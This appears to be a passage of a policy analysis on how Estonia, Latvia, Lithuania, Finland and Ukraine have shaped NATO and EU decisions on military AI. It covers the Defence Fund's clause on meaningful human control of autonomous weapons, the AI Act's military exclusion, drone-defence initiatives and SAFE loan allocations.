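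The Pentagon paid for the system's early development, US forces used it first, and an American company sold it to a command led by an American general. There is no public evidence that Washington forced the choice, and NATO may have chosen the system because it wanted a working product quickly. No European company could offer a system in comparable military use. But no frontline state is known to have proposed the purchase, and a small member could hardly have supplied an alternative.

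Maven is decision-support software, so the Geneva talks don't cover it, but NATO's principles do. Applying them would require commanders to know where a recommendation came from and officers to have enough time to reject it. Members could influence policy without changing the principles by asking for limits on how many targets one officer may approve in an hour, or for records of how often staff overrule the software.

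### Where does the evidence support a claim of influence?

| Area | Role of the frontline states | Evidence of influence on AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Six principles | Baltic states approved them | none public, and the wording is largely American |
| Tallinn centre | Estonia proposed it | strong for cyber defence, weak for AI |
| DIANA | Estonia won a joint bid to host it | limited to its location so far |
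| Innovation Ranges | Estonia, Finland and Latvia helped found them | good for testing |
| Joint programmes with Ukraine | Ukraine supplies combat experience and some of the money | good for priorities and spending |
| Drone Edge | eastern members wanted stronger drone defence | plausible, but its origin is unclear |
| Maven | none known | none |

Nearly all of these states' documented influence is on what NATO should buy and how to test it. This may be partly because Estonia and Latvia can offer allies a test range or a group of companies, while their positions on human control are too vague for allies to use easily. Estonia could try to do for AI what it did for cyber defence by proposing a common definition of the "final decision" on lethal force. Its allies could then accept, amend or reject the text, and outsiders could see whether it had changed NATO's policy.

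## How much influence do they have on EU rules and spending?

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland have helped change the EU's defence priorities and probably some of its spending, but there is no public evidence that they have shaped the EU's few rules on autonomous weapons. Ukraine, a candidate country without a vote, has gained access to EU defence programmes that few other non-members can use. As with NATO, a claim of influence needs evidence that a state's own efforts led to the change.

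### What the EU can decide

Defence remains largely national, and no EU institution can order Estonia or Finland to buy a drone or forbid them to use one. SIEPS's *Who calls the shots?*, a Swedish study of European defence, describes how governments take most EU foreign and defence policy decisions by unanimity and keep full control of their own defence resources.

The EU has more power over industry, research and the single market. On most of these subjects, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet, must both approve it. In the Council, a law usually needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The four frontline members have about 12 million of the EU's roughly 450 million people, or less than 3%. To block a law, they would normally need partners with about 145 million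 more people.

Each of the four states can veto the EU's long-term budget and non-binding joint statements on autonomous weapons, but not the laws that set conditions for defence research money.

The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, does not limit military AI. Article 2(3) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in European Student Think Tank, *Blind Spots in AI Governance*, 2025). The exclusion also covers systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. For example, a company outside the EU could use AI to analyse satellite images for the Lithuanian army without following the Act.

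The word "exclusively" leaves some difficult cases. An army radar that uses AI to classify drones is exempt, but Estonia's drone surveillance system on the eastern border belongs to the interior ministry. Lawyers would have to ask whether it serves only national security or also ordinary policing, such as catching smugglers.

Companies may also later want to sell military software to civilian customers. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* points out that a system built only for military use would not have gone through the Act's checks on risk management, data and cybersecurity. Frank Slijper of the peace organisation PAX warned that such systems might not meet EU standards if developers had trained them on classified or biased data. A Baltic drone company that hopes to sell its recognition software to ports or farms would benefit from documenting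 its training data from the start.

The EU's main AI law excludes military AI. Lingevicius's *Tracing Military AI in the EU* questions how well this exclusion matches reality, because the EU also helps fund defence projects that use AI with both civilian and military applications.

### The Defence Fund's clause on autonomous weapons

The EU has set enforceable conditions on autonomous weapons in some of the laws that govern its defence money. The first, from 2021, is an exclusion in the law on the European Defence Fund, and 2023 laws on ammunition production and joint weapons purchases contain similar ones. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) gives the Fund about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027, a third for research and two-thirds for development. The Fund does not pay for production, so armies cannot use it to stock weapons.

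Under Article 10(6), a project to develop lethal autonomous weapons cannot receive this money unless the weapons allow "meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking targets in strikes against humans. In *The European Defence Fund*, Turek (2024) called the regulation the first legally binding act at the international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

The clause is fairly narrow. It concerns strikes on humans, so it doesn't cover a drone that attacks unmanned radars, and it leaves unclear whether an attack on a crewed tank counts. It also requires only that human control be possible. A drone arguably meets this requirement if it has a mode that waits for a pilot's approval, even if its crew plans to switch to a mode that doesn't whenever jamming cuts the link. The regulation defines many terms, but not "meaningful human control".

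An exception allows the Fund to support early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes". An automatic gun that shoots down drones would likely qualify, though the main clause probably wouldn't exclude it anyway, since it fires at objects rather than people. The exception matters more for air defences that might also hit crewed aircraft. The pairing with early warning suggests that lawmakers had in mind systems that respond to an incoming attack, although a country that expects an invasion could call almost any weapon defensive. A gun that selects and shoots infantry at a border would be much harder to justify under the exception.

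Before the Commission signs a funding agreement, applicants assess the ethics of their own proposal, and the Commission and independent experts screen that assessment. The Commission must reject proposals it finds unacceptable. A government can still use its own money to develop a weapon excluded from EU funding.

The clause is closer to the Red Cross's proposed treaty than to the Geneva draft because it singles out attacks on people. Estonia opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons but already accepts this binding condition when its companies take EU grants. The two positions are compatible because Estonia can forgo a grant if it dislikes the condition, whereas a treaty would also limit what its army did with Estonian money.

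### Has anyone tried to change the clause?

Lawmakers amended the regulation in February 2024 and again in December 2025, but left the clause unchanged. The changes proposed in 2025 mostly concerned money and procedure. The European Commission wanted to let projects combine Fund money with other EU grants and let countries transfer regional development money to the Fund. A second package that year covered direct awards, multi-year programming and the cost of tests outside the EU, according to Mondaq's *The EU Defence Readiness Omnibus*.

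The clause could still disappear when the Fund ends in 2027. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on establishing the European Competitiveness Fund* (2025) would repeal the present Fund's regulation and move defence research into a much larger fund. A similar limit would then apply to EU-funded defence research after 2027 only if the new law contained one.

Parliament and the Council decide together on the replacement, the European Competitiveness Fund (European Parliament, *European Competitiveness Fund*). *Draft report* (Ehler and Nica, 2026) set out changes for Parliament to consider in April 2026, including €13 billion for defence research and innovation, according to Science|Business' *MEPs propose well-rounded defence R&D instruments*. That June, governments agreed most of their position but left the amounts open until they settle the next long-term budget (Council of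 the EU, *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)*, 2026).

This gives the frontline states an unusual opportunity to ask lawmakers for a definition of meaningful human control that suits an army whose communications are being jammed. For example, the definition could accept strict limits on where and how long a weapon operates in place of a radio link. None of the four is publicly known to have proposed such wording.

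In 2023 Idarand warned that a backlash against "killer robots" could stifle defence innovation in the EU. So far it has not, as the clause is unchanged and EU defence funding has grown. He also feared that banks would refuse to lend to robotics companies, and the rules on this have become somewhat clearer. In 2025 the Commission proposed a list of "controversial weapons" for sustainable investment benchmarks, the indexes that many green funds follow. According to Mondaq, the list included anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which are already banned by treaty, unlike autonomous weapons. A Lithuanian company might therefore find it easier to attract money from these funds for autonomous drones than for the mines that Lithuania has just made legal again.

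### Why the EU has a weak voice at the UN

The EU has a common position on autonomous weapons. According to the Lieber Institute, in Geneva the EU calls for human control over lethal force, supports the two-tier approach and insists that the CCW is the right forum. But its members disagree on the most important questions in the talks, such as whether new rules should be binding.

France wants flexibility, while Germany and especially Austria have pushed for stricter rules, according to *The Integration Of AI-Empowered Autonomous Weapon Systems In European Defence*. The European Parliament has also pressed for more regulation than many governments want. The article concludes that these differences make it harder for the EU to take a common position or lead on global norms.

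Estonia's objection to a treaty adds to the division and gives the country some blocking power, because the EU cannot demand a treaty on behalf of all its members while one of them opposes it. But persuading Estonia would not be enough, since Poland has also kept its distance from the UN resolutions. The Lieber Institute counts various Nordic and Baltic states among the more reserved European states. That description fits Estonia well but Finland less so, since Finland joined the call for negotiations in 2025.

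In *The European Union's missing voice*, Javadi, Onderco and Vanhoonacker (2025) asked why governments had mostly taken military AI to forums other than the EU. They doubted that the usual explanation, the EU's limited authority over defence, was sufficient, because the EU had found ways to give Ukraine strong support after 2022 and had previously taken part in arms control.

The study compared the preferences of Austria, France, Germany and the Netherlands across four forums from 2019 to 2024. The comparison was based on how binding each forum's results are and how far the forum involves people outside government. The forums differ roughly as follows.

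| Forum | Can it produce binding rules? | Who takes part? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | yes, in some areas | member governments and EU institutions |
| UN | yes, if states agree to a treaty | governments, with campaigners and experts attending |
| US-led political declaration | no | governments that endorse it |
| REAIM summits on responsible military AI | no | governments, companies, researchers and campaigners |

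Although the four states wanted different policies, they all turned to flexible forums where smaller groups of countries could work together. Javadi and colleagues concluded that this left the EU marginalised "not by default, but by design". Their account of where governments chose to work is persuasive, but it is harder to know whether those governments meant to weaken the EU's role or just found other forums more convenient.

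This pattern continued after the study period. Germany, France and the Netherlands signed another non-binding declaration on military AI in February 2026, as did Ukraine, ThePrint reported.

None of the study's four cases was a frontline state, so it cannot show why Estonia or Finland prefers one forum to another. Estonia seems to fit the pattern, since it endorsed the American declaration and opposes a treaty. However, at least one experienced Estonian diplomat, Idarand, wanted common standards within NATO and the EU.

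The Fund's clause shows that EU members can accept a binding limit within the EU even when they cannot agree to seek an international one. No single government could veto the clause, which affects only a small part of members' research money.

### How drone defence became an EU priority

The best evidence of the frontline states' influence comes from drone defence. In spring 2025 the Commission rejected an application from Estonia and Lithuania for funding towards the "drone wall" they and their neighbours had announced a year earlier.

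On 10 September 2025, hours after Russian drones had entered Poland, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that the EU must "heed the call of our Baltic friends" and build a drone wall. She said whose idea she was following, which is evidence that most claims of influence lack. The attack on Poland probably helped persuade other governments, but the Baltic states had been requesting a drone wall for more than a year.

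That October, a new EU defence roadmap included two projects that met many of the frontline states' demands. Eastern Flank Watch is meant to strengthen the EU's land border with Russia and Belarus, and the European Drone Defence Initiative to connect national systems for detecting and stopping drones. The drone initiative covers the whole EU, partly because members further west had seen unexplained drones over their own airports and did not want to pay only for the eastern border. The frontline states won wider support by accepting this broader scope.

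Most of the money still has to come from national budgets, EU loans or existing programmes. One of these programmes will probably pay for part of Estonia's border surveillance system. Neither of the two new projects settles what a weapon may attack without a human decision.

### Two letters asking for money

According to Lrytas' *Iš Baltijos šalių ir Lenkijos* (2026), a Lithuanian account of RFE/RL's August 2026 report, the European commissioners from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, not the Baltic governments, signed the leaked letter. They sent it to von der Leyen on 30 July, warning that airspace violations and drone incursions were already hurting business and public confidence in the region.

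In their letter, the commissioners asked for about €100 billion ($115 billion) to support investment and resilience in the frontline states. They wanted faster responses to power and gas failures, stocks of essential goods, shelters and evacuation routes, and better preparation for sabotage and cyberattacks. Almost all of these measures are civilian, so the letter is poor evidence of a campaign for military AI.

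In a second letter, this one from governments, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked the Commission in September for extra money to counter drones. The Finnish newspaper Iltalehti put the request at €500 million, though Lithuanian Defence Minister Robertas Kaunas did not confirm the amount, according to The Straits Times' *Baltic nations seek EU support to combat drones, Lithuania says* (2026). He said the three countries were considering buying the equipment together, preferably from European manufacturers.

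Lrytas' *Iš Baltijos šalių* (2026) reported that the ministers argued Russia might launch a drone attack on NATO's eastern flank to test whether allies would honour their promise to defend each other. The ministers' request is about 200 times smaller than the commissioners' and much more specific, which probably makes it easier to grant.

### Who benefits from the loans and grants?

The largest sum is in Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a €150 billion programme of cheap defence loans that EU governments approved in May 2025. Borrowers can use the loans for drones, drone defence and military AI, among other things. The table shows the Commission's provisional allocation of September 2025 and the amount per resident.

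| State | Loans (€ billion) | Loans per resident (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2.7 | about 1,900 |
| Latvia | 5.7 | about 3,000 |
| Lithuania | 6.4 | about 2,200 |
| Finland | 1.0 | about 180 |
| EU as a whole | 150 | about 330 |

The four states have less than 3% of the EU's population but got more than 10% of the loans, and the Baltic states account for nearly all of that share. This is weak evidence of influence, because the Commission based the allocation on what governments asked for, and countries that can already borrow cheaply, such as Germany, had little reason to apply. The Baltic states also have to repay the money, so their share mainly reflects how much they want to buy and how useful cheap credit is to them.

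The Defence Fund gives grants, but a country can rarely use it alone. Most projects need organisations from at least three countries. The rules also reward large companies for including small ones from other countries. If a French and a German manufacturer build a prototype for €10 million, the Fund would normally cover up to 20%, or €2 million. If a small Estonian company does a tenth of the work, the limit can rise to 40%, or €4 million.

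This gives Estonian robotics firms a good chance of joining projects that larger countries lead. The Commission sets the subjects each year with the approval of a committee of member states, so Estonia cannot choose them itself. A small country can still influence these choices if its experts bring a well-prepared proposal, but there is seldom a public record of such work.

### Ukraine's place in EU defence programmes

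In December 2025 the EU opened the Defence Fund to Ukraine. Until then, among non-members, only Norway and other countries in the European Economic Area could take part on similar terms. Once Ukraine has met the conditions for taking part, a Ukrainian company can apply for a grant with, for example, an Estonian and a Finnish company. The idea of adding Ukraine may have come from governments or Parliament, because the main aims the Commission gave for changing the Fund were combining grants and transferring money. It is unclear whether a frontline state proposed it.

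EU countries can also use SAFE loans to buy Ukrainian weapons. The Commission's proposal for the programme excluded most other non-members, including Britain unless it signed a security agreement, but made a general exception for Ukraine, according to Brussels Signal's *Commission excludes UK arms manufacturers from EU defence fund but not Ukraine* (2025). Lithuania could therefore borrow from the EU to buy drones that Ukrainian crews have tested in combat.

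Ukrainian developers who take Fund grants must also accept the clause on autonomous weapons, although Ukraine has no published law that defines such weapons. The makers of ZIR, the add-on that detects infantry and vehicles, have said they want a system that can find and attack targets independently. The Fund could support the system's navigation, or a version that waits for a pilot to approve attacks on people, but not a version that found and attacked infantry with no possibility of human control. Ukraine could pay for that version itself, so the clause might affect which projects Ukrainian companies submit to the Fund more than what the country's army uses.

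The Fund also requires that no outside country control the results of a project. A Ukrainian company that relied on American components with export restrictions might have to replace them. This could be worthwhile for Ukraine, because Washington has limited its satellite links.

### An Estonian, a Lithuanian and a Finn in Brussels

Three politicians from frontline states took important EU posts in December 2024. Kaja Kallas, a former Estonian prime minister, became the EU's foreign policy chief. Andrius Kubilius, a former Lithuanian prime minister, became the EU's first defence commissioner, and Henna Virkkunen of Finland took charge of technology. Kallas, Kubilius and the commissioner from Finland signed the July 2026 letter as commissioners, so all three appear to remain in office. The Commission's term runs until 2029.

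Their most important statements on military AI are official documents. In March 2025 Kallas and the Commission published a white paper that listed AI among seven areas in which Europe's armed forces had serious gaps. That November Virkkunen and Kubilius presented a plan to bring AI and other new technology into defence faster. Both documents treat AI mainly as something Europe needs more of and say little about when a weapon may attack without human approval. The EU's statements on that subject in Geneva follow what all members have agreed.

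Commissioners may not take instructions from any government, including their own, so Kallas cannot use her post to oppose a treaty just because Estonia opposes it. When she speaks for the EU on foreign policy, she must keep to positions that all 27 governments accept. The Commission approves proposals collectively, and five commissioners from the eastern flank are a small minority of its 27 members.

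But commissioners still keep their home countries' concerns in mind. A Lithuanian defence commissioner knows how close Vilnius is to Belarus, and he can decide which ministers to invite and which problems to raise first. In the July letter, five commissioners openly promoted their region's interests to the Commission president. They still had to ask her for the money, which shows the limits of their posts.

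### Have they changed rules, money or only priorities?

The change in priorities is the easiest to establish. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine War Forcing Europe to Become ‘Project of Peace With Arms’* (2026) quoted Estonian Prime Minister Michal calling the EU a "project of peace – but with arms". Russia's invasion was the main cause of this change, and countries far from the border would have rearmed without any Baltic campaign. But without the Baltic states and their neighbours, the EU would probably have taken up drone defence later and paid less attention to the eastern border.

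They also affect EU spending, but this effect is harder to measure. The Baltic states can borrow large sums, and Estonia is likely to get a grant for the kind of system that the Commission refused to fund in 2025. But the EU would have offered defence loans anyway, because Poland and many others wanted them and the United States was reducing its support. The next long-term budget will be a better test, since each of the four can veto it and their commissioners have already said what they want from it.

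There is no sign that the frontline states have influenced EU rules on military AI. The AI Act's military exclusion suits all governments that want to keep control of their armies, and no public record links the Defence Fund's clause to a frontline state. These states also have not used their combined expertise in robotics, drones and electronic warfare to offer the EU a definition of meaningful human control. They may prefer to leave the term vague. A precise definition could protect the weapons they need when communications are jammed, but Estonia and Finland would first have to settle their differences.
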